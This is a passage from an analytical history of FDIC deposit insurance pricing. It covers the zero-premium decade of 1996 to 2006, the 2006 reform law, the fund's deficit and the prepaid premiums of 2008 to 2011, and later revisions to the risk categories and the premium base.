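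The nine rates also left the timing problem from the 1990 study unsolved, because they depended on a bank's condition rather than the choices that led to it. The California Bankers Association complained that a local recession could push a bank into a worse class when it could least afford to pay, and compared this to raising a person's health insurance premium after they fall ill. The comparison is partly fair, but banks choose how heavily to lend to one industry or region. Congress had told the FDIC to consider such concentrations, but the nine-rate schedule did so only through their effect on an examiner's rating.

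### The fund refills early

In May 1991 a Treasury official told Congress that the fund would be more than $22 billion in deficit by the end of 1996. Two years later, the FDIC still expected the fund to take until 2002 to reach the 1.25 percent target. The fund reached it in May 1995 and held $24.7 billion by the middle of that year.

Premiums helped, bringing in $5.6 billion in 1994. But about two fifths of the improvement since 1991 came from reversing $12.8 billion of the earlier charges for expected failures. Only 13 banks failed in 1994. The American Bankers Association credited the 8-point spread with encouraging banks to improve, noting that the share of banks in the best class rose from 60 to 90 percent between 1993 and 1995. Falling interest rates and an economic recovery more likely explain most of the change. Banks' profits rose from $18 billion in 1991 to $32 billion in 1992,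 before any bank had paid a risk-based premium.

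## Ten years in which most banks paid nothing, 1996 to 2006

The bank fund reached its target in May 1995, so premiums no longer had to raise as much as a flat rate of 23 basis points would. On August 8 the FDIC's board cut the lowest rate from 23 to 4 basis points, backdated to June 1, and arranged to refund the difference with interest. On November 14 it cut every rate by a further 4 basis points, starting in January 1996. The safest banks then paid only the legal minimum of $2,000 a year.

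### From 4 basis points to zero

In August the board had refused to set a zero rate, which the American Bankers Association wanted. The association argued that once the fund was full, the FDIC could charge only what it needed to keep it there, and that interest on the fund's investments would be enough. The Independent Bankers Association of America asked for 2 basis points for the safest banks. The Center for Study of Responsive Law, founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, opposed any cut and wanted the reserve ratio to average 1.63 percent.

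The FDIC replied that it had to cover losses over decades, not just the next six months. It calculated that a steady rate of about 4.5 basis points would have balanced the fund's income and costs from 1950 to 1980, compared with 13 from 1980 to 1994 and 7 over the whole period. It chose an average near the bottom of that range because it expected the reforms of the early 1990s to make failures less costly, though it admitted there was "little empirical basis" for saying by how much.

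Three months later the board gave the safest banks what the American Bankers Association had asked for. The evidence on risk was the same as in August, but the outlook for the fund had improved. According to the FDIC's *Assessments; Adjustment of Assessment Rate Schedule for BIF-Assessable Deposits* (1995), the fund would earn about $620 million in interest in the first half of 1996 and spend $215 million on operations. Even with $600 million of losses and fast deposit growth, its reserve ratio would probably stay at 1.25 percent. The law required the FDIC to hold the ratio at that level, so the board concluded that it had to cut rates.

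In the same notice, the board set out its doubts. About 55 percent of the institutions that failed between 1980 and 1994 had held one of the top two examination ratings three years earlier, so a good rating did not prove that a bank was low-risk. A bank with $10 billion in deposits would pay the same $2,000 as a bank with $10 million, and neither would pay more if its deposits grew. New banks would get insurance almost free without having helped to build the fund.

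FDIC chairman Ricki Helfer defended the cut by describing banks' earlier payments as "in the nature of prepaid insurance". The FDIC (1995) estimated that the second cut would save banks $946 million a year. Two weeks later, the FDIC told banks in a letter, *Assessment Rates for the First Semiannual Assessment Period of 1996* (1995), that it still thought an average of 4 to 5 basis points was right over the long run, though it was now charging about a tenth of that.

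### The 1996 Act

The new schedule kept the nine classes from 1993. Rates are in basis points of domestic deposits:

| | A: healthy | B: supervisory concern | C: substantial concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Adequately capitalized | 3 | 10 | 24 |
| Undercapitalized | 10 | 24 | 27 |

Savings institutions were still paying 23 to 31 basis points because their separate fund had a balance of only 0.37 percent of insured deposits in mid-1995. The gap in rates gave them a strong reason to move deposits into the bank fund. Congress responded with the Deposit Insurance Funds Act, which became law on September 30, 1996, and imposed a one-time charge of 65.7 basis points on deposits insured by the savings fund. The charge brought that fund up to 1.25 percent. The FDIC then extended the banks' premium schedule to savings institutions.

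The act also amended the Federal Deposit Insurance Act so that the FDIC could charge premiums "only to the extent necessary" to keep each fund at its target or restore it, except for banks that were less than well capitalized or had at least moderately severe weaknesses. While a fund was full, the FDIC therefore could not charge the best of the nine risk classes, but it could still charge the other eight. Congress also dropped the $2,000 minimum.

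Garnett and colleagues attribute the zero rate to this act, but the FDIC had adopted it more than ten months earlier, according to the chronology in its *Assessment Rate Cases and Outlook for DIF*. The order matters because until September 1996 the board could have restored the 4-point rate by a simple vote if it judged that the fund needed the money. After that, it could not charge sound banks for risk alone unless Congress changed the law.

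### What the schedule left unpriced

About 92 percent of banks in the bank fund qualified for the zero rate at the start, and about 95 percent of all insured institutions did over the decade. In 2000, banks paying the zero rate held 97 percent of the deposits on which the bank fund could charge premiums, according to figures Kaufman compiled in *FDIC Reform*, a 2002 Cato Institute paper. The average rate in 2000 was 0.14 basis points, or $1.40 per $100,000 of deposits.

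The new schedule was a stronger deterrent than the 1993 schedule for banks at risk of leaving the best class. Falling from the best class to the worst would add $2.7 million a year to the premiums of a bank with $1 billion in deposits, compared with $800,000 before. The new rates also gave more weight to examiners' judgments, which had predicted failure better than capital levels had. In 1993, a well-capitalized bank in group C and an undercapitalized bank in group A both paid 29 basis points. Under the new schedule, the first paid 17 and the second paid 10.

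But a bank felt this pressure only when its capital or rating was close to slipping. Until then, it could shift into riskier loans or double in size without paying a premium. The break-even premium for the best class was roughly 3 basis points on average, and some banks in that class were clearly riskier than others. The FDIC's *Options Paper August 2000* (2000) said pricing had become "a penalty system for the few, rather than a priced service for all".

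New banks gained the most. By March 2000, 844 banks and thrifts had opened since the funds were refilled, and most had never paid a premium. They held more than $44 billion in insured deposits, and backing those deposits at 1.25 percent took $550 million that other banks had contributed. In 2005 the FDIC's chairman, Donald Powell, told Congress that more than 1,100 new banks held $262 billion in deposits and had never paid to insure them. If all of those deposits were insured, backing them at 1.25 percent took about $3.3 billion.

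Established banks could also add insured deposits without paying premiums. The FDIC described one bank whose insured deposits rose from $19 million to $1.2 billion in four years without any acquisitions, and another whose insured deposits fell from $763 million to $423 million. The second bank had paid considerably more in premiums during the 1990s. In early 2000 an investment company announced that it would move customers' cash into insured accounts at its own banks, and press reports put the possible total at $100 billion. A transfer of that size would by itself have lowered the bank fund's reserve ratio by about 0.05 percentage points.

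### Free insurance now, 23 basis points later

If the ratio fell below 1.25 percent and the FDIC could not restore it within a year, the zero rate would end and the 23-basis-point minimum would apply again. A sound bank with $1 billion in deposits could go from paying nothing to paying about $2.3 million a year, probably during a recession. At the end of 2001 the bank fund's ratio was 1.26 percent, so growth of only about 1 percent in insured deposits would have pushed it below 1.25 percent.

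In 1995, about 400 of the bankers who wrote to the FDIC wanted surplus money returned because they believed it would do more good in their communities than in the fund. But the threat of sudden premium increases weakens this argument. The FDIC estimated in 2000 that premiums in a bad period could take almost $9 billion from banks' pre-tax income, which might reduce lending by more than $65 billion. By the same ratio, the $946 million that banks saved each year from the November 1995 premium cut could have supported about $7 billion of lending. The zero rate therefore probably helped lending in good years, when banks had plenty of capital anyway, at the risk of a much larger cut in lending in a bad one.

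Sherrill Shaffer, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, estimated the cost of this instability in *Deposit Insurance Pricing* (1997). Shaffer called both the zero rate and the earlier rate of 23 basis points overreactions, the first to good times and the second to bad. Unsteady premiums make banks' profits less steady, so investors demand a higher return for holding bank shares. Shaffer put the extra cost at $1.2 billion a year, or $4.4 billion if losses varied as much as they had since 1980. A steady average rate of 9 to 15 basis points would avoid this cost by letting the fund's balance vary instead of the premiums.

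These costs are probably too high. Shaffer assumed that banks would pay for each year's losses in full that year, but the law gave the FDIC up to 15 years to refill the fund after a large loss. The proposed rate was also two or three times what the FDIC thought necessary, partly because the FDIC assumed the reforms would reduce losses, while Shaffer doubted that any such reduction would last.

In *FDIC Insurance Scam*, Ralph Nader called the zero rate a giveaway worth $5 billion to $6 billion a year and complained that banks had raised their fees anyway. That figure is measured against the 23 basis points banks had paid while refilling the fund. Measured against the 4 to 5 basis points that the FDIC considered right for the long run, banks saved closer to $1 billion a year at first. Nader also rejected the idea that the fund belonged to the banks, quoting Richard Carnell, a former Treasury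 official, who said that people insured by a private company do not own its reserves.

### The case for making banks pay afterwards

George Kaufman, a finance professor at Loyola University Chicago, defended the existing rules for refilling the fund. A private insurer builds up reserves partly so that customers will trust it to pay. The FDIC has less need for reserves, because depositors expect the government to stand behind it. He argued that taxpayers were protected mainly by the rule that made surviving banks replace losses quickly. As long as that rule stayed in force, losses would have to exhaust the capital of the whole banking industry before the Treasury had to cover any.

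The FDIC wanted more time to refill the fund after a loss. Kaufman opposed this because the longer the FDIC waited to raise premiums, the more likely the fund was to run out, and taxpayers might then have to pay. Banks would also lose a reason to press the FDIC to close failing competitors early, since the threat of a 23-basis-point premium gave them a direct interest in keeping the FDIC's losses small.

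The second reason depends on banks being able to influence how the FDIC deals with other banks. Shaffer, considering a related idea, doubted that more than 9,000 scattered banks could police one another. Kaufman also conceded that banks which fail under such a system may never have paid anything toward their own losses, and that some smoothing of premiums might be desirable. As an alternative, he suggested letting the fund move between a fixed floor and ceiling, while keeping the rule for rapid increases once the fund hit the floor.

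Kaufman had further doubts about risk-based pricing. The FDIC's loss depends partly on how soon regulators close a failing bank, so setting an accurate premium would require predicting the regulators' behavior as well as the bank's. Banks would also shift toward any risks that the FDIC priced too low, as the agency had warned in 1983. These are good reasons to expect errors in any premium schedule, but they are a weaker defense of the zero rate, which underpriced every risk a bank could take without leaving the best class.

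### Six years of reform proposals

The FDIC began a full review under its chairman, Donna Tanoue, in March 2000 and published its options paper that August. In April 2001 it sent Congress recommendations to merge the two funds and charge every bank for risk, however full the fund was. It also proposed replacing the fixed 1.25 percent target with a more flexible one, basing any rebates on each bank's past payments, and raising the $100,000 coverage limit in line with inflation.

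Kaufman and Nader both opposed the higher coverage limit because they thought it would encourage the kind of risk-taking seen in the 1980s. Kaufman also opposed the slower refill. Nader supported charging all banks but opposed rebates, and accused Congress of using the word "reform" to hide new risks for taxpayers.

Reform bills followed for several years. The *Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2003* and the *Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005* both included a section repealing the special rules on "free deposit insurance". The second passed as part of a package of budget cuts, signed on February 8, 2006. Eubanks (2008), in *Federal Deposit and Share Insurance*, reports that the Congressional Budget Office expected the reform to bring in a net $2.5 billion over ten years, which suited a bill meant to reduce the deficit.

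### The terms of the 2006 law

The FDIC could now charge every bank a premium based on risk, even when the fund was full, as it had asked to do. It could also set the fund's target size each year, between 1.15 and 1.50 percent of insured deposits. If the fund fell below 1.15 percent, the FDIC normally had five years to restore it and no longer had to charge at least 23 basis points. The two insurance funds merged into the Deposit Insurance Fund. The coverage limit stayed at $100,000 for ordinary accounts, with possible adjustments for inflation, but rose to $250,000 for retirement accounts.

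In return, banks that had helped to refill the funds before 1997 received about $4.7 billion in credits toward future premiums. The credits eased the move to the new system and dealt with free riding, since older banks could use them while most new banks had to pay in cash. But they also delayed much of the fund's new income. At 5 basis points, premiums from all banks would have been about $3.1 billion a year, so the credits were worth about 18 months of premiums.

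Congress also required the FDIC to pay dividends to banks. If the fund's reserve ratio ended a year above 1.35 percent, the FDIC had to return half of the excess up to 1.50 percent and everything above that. The board could suspend these payments in some circumstances. The dividends resembled the rebates that began in 1950.

The new rules didn't take effect until the end of 2006, and in May the FDIC had to decide whether to keep the zero rate for another six months. The reserve ratio was already falling because insured deposits were growing faster than the fund. Arthur Murton, who ran the FDIC's insurance and research division, estimated in *DIF Assessment Rates for the Second Semiannual Assessment Period of 2006* (2006) that the ratio would drop from 1.25 to 1.20 percent by the end of the year. He told the board that either keeping or raising rates would be justified. An extra 4 basis points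 a year would have raised about $1.25 billion in those six months.

Murton recommended no increase, mainly because the new system would start soon. The staff had tested how banks would cope with severe losses on mortgages, commercial property and other loans, and found no serious concern. But Murton cautioned that the tests relied on past crises and that newer, riskier kinds of mortgage might make future losses worse. The board kept the zero rate. The FDIC (2006) noted that no insured bank had failed since June 2004, and its acting chairman, Martin Gruenberg, warned banks to expect a substantial charge later in the year.

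In November the board set the target at 1.25 percent. Several commenters had asked for a lower one, citing the industry's good health and the small number of failures, according to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance Assessments* (2006). One commenter wanted 1.50 percent, noting that the fund had fallen from 1.24 percent in 1981 to below zero ten years later. The FDIC told those who wanted a lower target that a fund should grow in good times so that it can shrink in bad ones. From January 2007 it charged every bank at least 5 basis points, though credits covered most of the early bills.

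### What 5 basis points a year would have raised

Suppose the FDIC had charged every bank an extra 5 basis points from 1996 to 2006, close to the average it considered right for the long run. Kaufman's figures put the bank fund's premium base at about $2.6 trillion at the end of 1996. Murton's estimate for the second half of 2006 implies a base of about $6.25 trillion for banks and savings institutions together. If savings institutions are included from 1997 and the missing years are filled in by assuming steady growth, the yearly bases add up to roughly $50 trillion:

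$50 trillion × 0.05% = $25 billion

With interest at 4.5 percent, about what the fund earned in 2006, the total comes to around $30 billion. The fund would have held about $80 billion at the end of 2006 instead of $50.2 billion, with a reserve ratio of about 1.9 percent instead of 1.21 percent.

The bank failures of 2008 to 2013 cost the fund more than $70 billion, so the extra money would have covered about two fifths of the losses. It would also have kept the fund above zero at the end of 2009, when the actual balance was about −$21 billion. This estimate assumes the same banks would have failed at the same cost, because an equal charge on all banks would not have discouraged risk.

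It also assumes that Congress would have let the FDIC keep the money. At the time, no bank had failed for more than two years, and a ratio of 1.9 percent would have been close to the record set in 1941. Under the dividend rules in the 2006 law, the FDIC would have had to return about $18 billion of the $30 billion unless its board suspended the payment. The remaining $12 billion would not have kept the fund out of deficit in 2009.

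## The fund runs out and is refilled, 2008 to 2011

When the FDIC began charging every bank again in January 2007, its reserve ratio was 1.21 percent. Its staff's stress tests had shown no serious cause for concern, and banks had gone longer without a failure than at any other time in the FDIC's history. The FDIC expected the ratio to reach 1.25 percent by 2009, assuming the industry stayed strong. But credits under the 2006 law offset most of the first year's premiums, and the ratio ended 2007 at 1.22 percent. In March 2008, with banks already weakening, the FDIC raised its forecast of losses but still expected to reach 1.25 percent on time, so it did not change its rates.

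Twenty-five banks failed in 2008, 140 in 2009 and 157 in 2010, according to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter in the agency's history of the crisis. By the end of 2013 the total had reached 489. One of the first large failures was IndyMac, a mortgage lender with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators closed it in July 2008, and the FDIC soon estimated its own loss at almost $9 billion.

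The fund's balance is its assets minus its liabilities, and the liabilities include money set aside for banks the FDIC expects to fail. The table shows both amounts in billions of dollars, using the first published figures for December 2008.

| End of | Fund balance | Set aside for expected failures | Balance before setting money aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 52.8 | 0.6 | 53.4 |
| June 2008 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 55.8 |
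| September 2008 | 34.6 | 11.7 | 46.3 |
| December 2008 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| December 2009 | −20.9 | 44 | 23 |

The reserve ratio fell from 1.19 percent in March 2008 to 0.40 percent at the end of the year. The fund's balance kept falling through 2009, dropped below zero in the third quarter and reached its lowest point in December.

The FDIC had trouble forecasting the fund's balance even a few days ahead. On December 22, 2008, its *Risk Based Assessments* (2008) projected a year-end balance of $28 billion, but the FDIC later reported $19 billion.

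### A five-year deadline

Once the ratio fell below 1.15 percent, the FDIC had 90 days to adopt a restoration plan. The 2006 law limited the plan to five years unless there were "extraordinary circumstances". The FDIC adopted a plan on October 7, 2008, and committed to update its forecasts at least twice a year and adjust rates to match.

Murton (2008), in *Restoration Plan, Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Risk-Based Assessments*, calculated the rate that the safest banks would have to pay, before adjustments, for the FDIC to meet the deadline. These are the results if insured deposits grew by 5 percent a year:

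| Cost of failures, 2008 to 2013 | Lowest rate needed (basis points) |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 5 |
| $30 billion | 7 |
| $40 billion | 9 |
| $50 billion | 11 |
| $60 billion | 14 |
| $70 billion | 16 |

Murton's best estimate of the cost of the failures was $40 billion, and the staff proposed a lowest rate of 10 basis points to leave some margin. The failures eventually cost more than $70 billion, which would have required a lowest rate of at least 16 basis points according to this table.

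The FDIC needed until April 2009 to revise its risk formula, so for the first quarter of 2009 it added 7 basis points to every bank's rate. Most banks' rates rose from between 5 and 7 basis points to between 12 and 14, and the riskiest banks' rates rose from 43 to 50. The FDIC expected the increase to bring in an extra $1.2 billion over the quarter and to reduce profitable banks' pre-tax income by 3.4 percent. Being safe still saved a bank the same number of basis points, but the safest banks now paid about a quarter of the top rate instead of less than an eighth. From April, rates ran from 12 to 45 basis points before adjustments.

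Bankers' associations asked for a smaller premium increase and a longer deadline for refilling the fund. One argued that the circumstances were extraordinary because the FDIC had just used emergency powers to guarantee banks' debts. In December the FDIC replied that it was too early to call them extraordinary. In February 2009 it extended the deadline to seven years, citing extraordinary circumstances. Congress raised the normal limit to eight years in May, and the FDIC adopted the longer period in September.

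### Why premiums rise when banks are weakest

A fixed target with a short deadline makes premiums procyclical. Bank failures shrink the fund below its target. The FDIC then has to collect enough to refill it and pay for further failures, and a short deadline concentrates those premiums in the years when banks earn least. Once the fund is full again, the FDIC needs less money and banks press for lower rates.

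Risk-based pricing adds to the effect, because a recession worsens banks' ratings and finances. In mid-2006, about 45 percent of small, established banks in the best risk category would have qualified for its lowest rate. Two years later, only 28 percent did, though the FDIC had not changed its rate schedule.

To see how much the deadline matters, suppose failures cost the fund $40 billion and banks pay premiums on $7 trillion of deposits, about the actual amount in mid-2008. Suppose also that banks earn $25 billion before premiums and tax in the first year, $50 billion in the second and $100 billion a year after that. These earnings are invented, and the example ignores interest and growth in deposits.

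| Time to recover the loss | Yearly charge | Rate (basis points) | Share of earnings, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $40 billion | 57 | 160% | none | none |
| Five years | $8 billion | 11 | 32% | 16% | 8% |
| Eight years | $5 billion | 7 | 20% | 10% | 5% |

With one year to pay, banks would owe $15 billion more than they earned, and the difference would come out of their capital just when they needed it to absorb bad loans. With eight years, they would pay the same total, but most of it after their earnings had recovered.

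The rules in force before 2006, with their 23-basis-point minimum, were closer to the one-year case. In the example, 23 basis points is about $16 billion, or 64 percent of the first year's earnings.

A slow refill leaves the fund weak for longer, as Kaufman had warned. Three years into the eight-year schedule, banks would have replaced only $15 billion of the $40 billion. No second wave of failures came after 2010, so the objection went untested.

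### The special assessment of 2009

By February 2009 the FDIC thought the fund might run out within the year even at the new rates. On February 27 the agency adopted a special assessment of 20 basis points of domestic deposits, to be paid in September on top of regular premiums. More than 14,000 people and organizations sent comments, most warning that the assessment could seriously harm banks at a bad time.

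In May the FDIC replaced the original charge with one of 5 basis points on a bank's total assets minus its core capital, capped at 10 basis points of the bank's regular premium base. The new charge raised $5.5 billion. The original would have raised about $15 billion, judging by the comparison in the final rule, *Special Assessments* (Federal Register, 2009).

The change also moved some of the cost to large banks, which rely less on domestic deposits. A bank with $1 billion in assets, $100 million in core capital and $800 million in domestic deposits would have paid $1.6 million under the February rule and $450,000 under the final rule. A bank with the same assets and capital but only $400 million in domestic deposits would have paid $800,000 under the February rule and $400,000 under the final rule, the most the cap allowed.

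The FDIC could set a smaller charge mainly because Congress had raised its Treasury credit line from $30 billion to $100 billion, with a temporary option to go up to $500 billion. The old limit dated from 1991, and the industry's assets had more than tripled since then. With more credit available to cover unexpected losses, the FDIC did not need to collect as much from banks in advance. The larger line therefore saved banks money in 2009 even though the FDIC did not draw on it. Income from a surcharge on FDIC-guaranteed bank debt also helped reduce the charge.

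Many commenters wanted the FDIC to borrow the money instead. But a loan adds as much to the fund's liabilities as to its assets, so it can't raise the balance. The FDIC wanted to keep the balance above zero because it feared that a negative balance would make people doubt its ability to protect depositors. It also wanted to save the credit line for unforeseen losses. Other proposals included selling bonds and letting banks buy a stake in the FDIC, both of which needed new legislation.

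Healthy banks asked the FDIC to charge risky ones more. The FDIC refused because the charge was meant to rebuild the fund, and because a risk-based charge on top of regular premiums would have been too heavy for the weakest banks. Some commenters also feared a spiral in which the charge reduced a bank's earnings, examiners lowered its rating, and its regular premium went up. The FDIC said it would tell examiners to disregard the charge when rating banks.

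The FDIC estimated in its Federal Register notice that the charge would lower profitable banks' 2009 pre-tax income by 5.1 percent. The charge equaled about 7 basis points of domestic deposits. Regular premiums averaged at least 13 basis points, so the year's total was roughly 20, not far below the 23 that the 2006 reform was supposed to spare banks in a crisis.

Banks paid the special assessment on September 30, 2009, but the fund still ended that day with a negative balance.

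### A deficit with cash in hand

The FDIC could still pay depositors. On September 30 the fund had almost $63 billion in assets, including about $23 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly. As in 1991, the balance was negative because the FDIC had deducted its expected losses on banks that were still open.

Deducting these losses was prudent, since many of the banks did fail. But it made the balance depend partly on forecasts, which were unreliable. In May 2009 the FDIC expected failures to cost $70 billion over five years. By September, *Special Assessment, Restoration Plan and Proposal for Maintaining Fund Liquidity* (Murton, 2009) put the cost at about $100 billion for 2009 to 2013. The actual cost for those years was little more than half the September forecast, if the FDIC's estimate of $18.9 billion for the 2008 failures was about right.

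The shortage of cash was the more urgent problem. In June 2008 nearly all of the fund's assets had been cash or easily sold securities. Each bank failure used up some of these assets and left the FDIC with claims on loans and property that took time to sell. Murton warned that from early 2010 the FDIC would need more cash than it had.

### Three years of premiums in advance

On September 29, 2009, the FDIC proposed that banks prepay their premiums for the last quarter of 2009 and all of 2010, 2011 and 2012. It adopted the final rule in November and collected $45.7 billion on December 30, more than eight times what the special assessment had raised.

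The FDIC calculated each bank's bill from its premium rate on September 30, 2009. It assumed deposits would grow by 5 percent a year and added 3 basis points to the rate for 2011 and 2012, when it planned to raise every bank's rate. A bank with $1 billion in deposits and a rate of 15 basis points paid about $6 million in advance, four times its normal yearly premium.

The payment did not immediately reduce the bank's profits. The bank exchanged $6 million in cash for a prepaid expense, an asset, and then recorded a cost of about $380,000 for the first quarter the payment covered. A special assessment of the same size would have reduced its pre-tax profit by $6 million at once. The FDIC gained cash but recorded an equal liability because it had not yet earned the premiums, so the fund's balance did not change.

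The FDIC also kept risk-based pricing when banks paid in advance. Each quarter it calculated each bank's premium from the bank's current condition and deducted that amount from the prepaid sum. A bank whose rating worsened used up its prepaid sum sooner and then had to pay in cash. The FDIC would refund whatever remained after June 2013.

Murton had considered the two further special assessments that the May rule allowed. Together they would have raised about $11 billion, too little to eliminate either the deficit or the cash shortage. They would also have reduced the earnings of an industry that made $5.5 billion in the first quarter of 2009 and lost $3.7 billion in the second. The FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2009) named higher deposit insurance premiums as one cause of that loss, though bad loans were the main one.

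Borrowing from the Treasury was a more serious alternative. Its supporters argued that this was the kind of emergency the credit line was for, and that the public already believed banks had been bailed out. Opponents feared that the Treasury would attach conditions or that depositors would lose confidence. The FDIC objected that banks would eventually have to pay the interest, and it wanted banks to keep funding the insurance system directly. Its staff also believed that prepaid premiums, unlike a Treasury loan, would not count toward the limit on the national debt.

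The FDIC's argument for paying no interest on the prepayments was weak. It refused because interest would have made them loans, which banks could by law decline to make. According to the Federal Register's *Prepaid Assessments* (2009), the agency needed a compulsory payment to be sure of raising enough. But as some bankers pointed out, the banks were in effect making the FDIC an interest-free loan. If they could have earned 1 percent on the money, they gave up as much as $457 million in the first year.

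Most commenters still preferred paying in advance to another special assessment. The FDIC could exempt banks that the payment would endanger, and banks could transfer their prepaid premiums to one another. Some bankers warned that they would have to lend less. Even after the payment, though, cash and balances at other institutions averaged 8 percent of banks' assets, compared with 5 percent from 2003 to 2007. Total lending was already falling, so these figures can't rule out some effect on individual banks.

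After the payment, the FDIC's cash and easily sold securities never fell below $34 billion at the end of any month. Loss-sharing agreements also reduced the cash it needed. A healthy bank took over a failed bank's loans, and the FDIC promised to cover part of any later losses instead of paying the full cost at the start.

### Support from outside the fund

The fund's losses would probably have been much larger without other government support. The Treasury invested in banks through the Troubled Asset Relief Program, giving them more capital to absorb losses before the FDIC had to pay. The Federal Reserve supported the market for companies' short-term debt. The FDIC itself guaranteed no-interest checking accounts and new bank debt through a program with its own fees and reserves. These guarantees helped banks keep funding that lenders and large depositors might otherwise have withdrawn.

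The total of 489 failures excludes banks that the government helped stay open because their collapse might have endangered the financial system. No one knows how many more banks would have failed without that support. If the FDIC had paid out $700 billion to protect depositors at a single very large bank and lost a tenth of it, that failure would have cost about as much as all 489.

The $70 billion is therefore the cost left after taxpayers had taken on some of the risk. Several state bankers' associations argued that weak banks rescued because of their importance to the financial system should pay more for insurance, and a community bank group wanted a separate premium for the danger that large banks posed to the system. When the FDIC switched to assets as the base for the special assessment, large banks bore more of the cost, but rescued banks paid the same rate as the others.

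### Back above zero

In October 2010, the FDIC's *Assessment Dividends, Assessment Rates and Designated Reserve Ratio* (2010) lowered the loss forecast for 2010 to 2014 from $60 billion to $52 billion. The Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation passed that July, had raised the minimum reserve ratio to 1.35 percent but given the FDIC until September 2020 to reach it. Because it expected lower losses and had more time, the FDIC canceled the 3-basis-point increase planned for 2011.

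Besides supplying cash, the prepaid premiums gradually rebuilt the fund's balance. Each quarter, the FDIC counted another part of the money as income, which reduced the liability it had recorded in 2009. The fund rose above zero in the second quarter of 2011, after seven quarters in deficit. The FDIC protected insured depositors throughout, which supports Kaufman's argument that their confidence depends more on the government's backing than on the size of the fund. The reserve ratio did not pass 1.15 percent again until the second quarter of 2016, eight years after it had fallen below that level.

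## Rebuilding the formula: new risk measures and a wider base, 2007 to 2016

While the fund was running out and recovering, the FDIC also rewrote the formula that divides premiums among banks. It made the first changes in January 2007, using powers Congress had granted the year before, and made more in 2009, 2011 and 2016.

### Four categories instead of nine

The FDIC merged the nine classes of 1993 into four, combining those whose banks had failed at similar rates. Risk Category I was the old best class, which held well-capitalized banks with an examination rating of 1 or 2. Most banks belonged to it, so the FDIC set a range of rates for them, from 5 to 7 basis points of domestic deposits. Each of the other categories had a single rate.

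To place a small bank (one with less than $10 billion in assets) within the range, the FDIC combined its examination ratings with five ratios from the bank's accounts, which measured capital, profits, late payments, bad loans and loans written off. Garnett and colleagues explain that the FDIC used data from 1984 to 2005 to find which ratios best predicted a downgrade to a rating of 3 or worse within a year. It predicted downgrades instead of failures because hardly any banks had failed in the years before 2006. The FDIC left out the money banks set aside for bad loans, because otherwise a bank could have cut its premium by setting aside too little.

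For large banks, the FDIC gave equal weight to examination ratings and to private agencies' ratings of the banks' debt, which it had refused to use in the 1990s. It could also move a large bank's rate by up to half a basis point if other evidence pointed to more or less risk. In the third quarter of 2008, it adjusted the rates of 16 banks, raising 14 of them. On $10 billion of deposits, half a basis point is only $500,000 a year.

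New banks, which had gained most from the zero rate, paid the top rate in Category I for their first five years. The FDIC considered a surcharge for fast growth but decided against it, partly because a growing bank would now pay more anyway as its deposits rose. That increase covered the bank's larger size but did not account for the extra risk that often comes with fast growth.

### How well the categories sorted banks

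Garnett and colleagues also report how many banks in each category failed within five years, using categories from 2007 to 2012 and failures through 2017. The last column of the table gives the break-even premium for each failure rate, again assuming that the FDIC loses 20 percent of deposits when a bank fails. Rates and premiums are in basis points.

| Category | Banks in it | Rate, 2007–2008 | Failed within five years | Break-even premium |
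|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, safest quarter | Well capitalized, rated 1 or 2 | 5 to 7 for all of Category I | 0.51% | 2 |
| I, second quarter | | | 0.83% | 3 |
| I, third quarter | | | 1.99% | 8 |
| I, riskiest quarter | | | 4.57% | 18 |
| II | Others rated 1 to 3, unless undercapitalized | 10 | 4.82% | 19 |
| III | Undercapitalized and rated 1 to 3, or rated 4 or 5 with more capital | 28 | 13.09% | 52 |
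| IV | Undercapitalized and rated 4 or 5 | 43 | 60.60% | 242 |

The formula ranked the groups correctly, since the failure rate rose at every step, but it set their prices much too close together. Within Category I, banks in the riskiest quarter failed nine times as often as those in the safest quarter but paid at most 2 basis points more. They failed almost as often as Category II banks, which paid at least 3 basis points more than any bank in Category I. A bank in that riskiest quarter with $1 billion in deposits had an expected loss of about $1.8 million a year and paid no more than $700,000.

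These years were among the worst in the FDIC's history, so a premium meant to break even over good and bad years could be lower. It would still need to differ much more between the safest and riskiest banks in Category I. The FDIC held down rates in the lower categories because it feared for weak banks, as it had in 1993, but sound banks could easily have paid a few more basis points. The FDIC kept the range of their rates narrow because it wanted premiums to be predictable and because a wider range would have overcharged some banks if the formula got their risk wrong.

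### Charging for the cost of a failure

In April 2009 the FDIC widened the range of rates in Category I from 2 basis points to 4, about what its historical data supported. It also began adjusting every bank's rate for how the bank raised its money, which affects how much the FDIC loses if the bank fails.

Banks with long-term unsecured debt received a discount because, when a bank fails, the holders of this debt absorb losses before the FDIC and uninsured depositors do. The discount was 40 basis points multiplied by the ratio of this debt to domestic deposits, up to a maximum of 5 basis points. A bank with $1 billion in domestic deposits and $50 million of such debt saved 2 basis points, or $200,000 a year.

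Secured borrowing had the opposite effect. Suppose two banks each raise $1 billion, one entirely from domestic deposits and the other from $600 million of deposits and $400 million of loans secured on its mortgages. At 12 basis points of deposits, the first would have owed $1.2 million and the second $720,000. Yet if the second bank failed, its secured lenders could take the mortgages, leaving less for the FDIC to sell. The FDIC therefore added a surcharge when secured borrowing exceeded 25 percent of domestic deposits. According to the FDIC's *Assessments, Assessment Base and Rates* (2010), this could raise a bank's rate by at most 50 percent. At that maximum, the second bank would have owed $1.08 million, still less than the first.

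The third adjustment raised rates by up to 10 basis points for banks outside Category I that got more than 10 percent of their domestic deposits through brokers. In Category I, the FDIC raised rates only for banks that combined heavy use of certain brokered deposits with rapid growth, although about two years earlier it had decided not to charge banks for growing fast.

The FDIC also added the financial ratios it used for small banks to the formula for large banks in Category I, because examination and debt ratings had often changed too slowly to show that large banks were weakening.

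### A wider premium base

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 changed the premium base from domestic deposits to total assets minus tangible equity. Senators Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas and Jon Tester of Montana sponsored the change, arguing mainly that it was fairer. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets held about 20 percent of the industry's assets but paid 30 percent of premiums, because they relied more on domestic deposits than large banks. "Community banks didn't cause the problems," Hutchison told the Senate. She also argued that a bank's assets were a better measure of its risk than its deposits, since bad mortgages and the securities built from them had caused the crisis.

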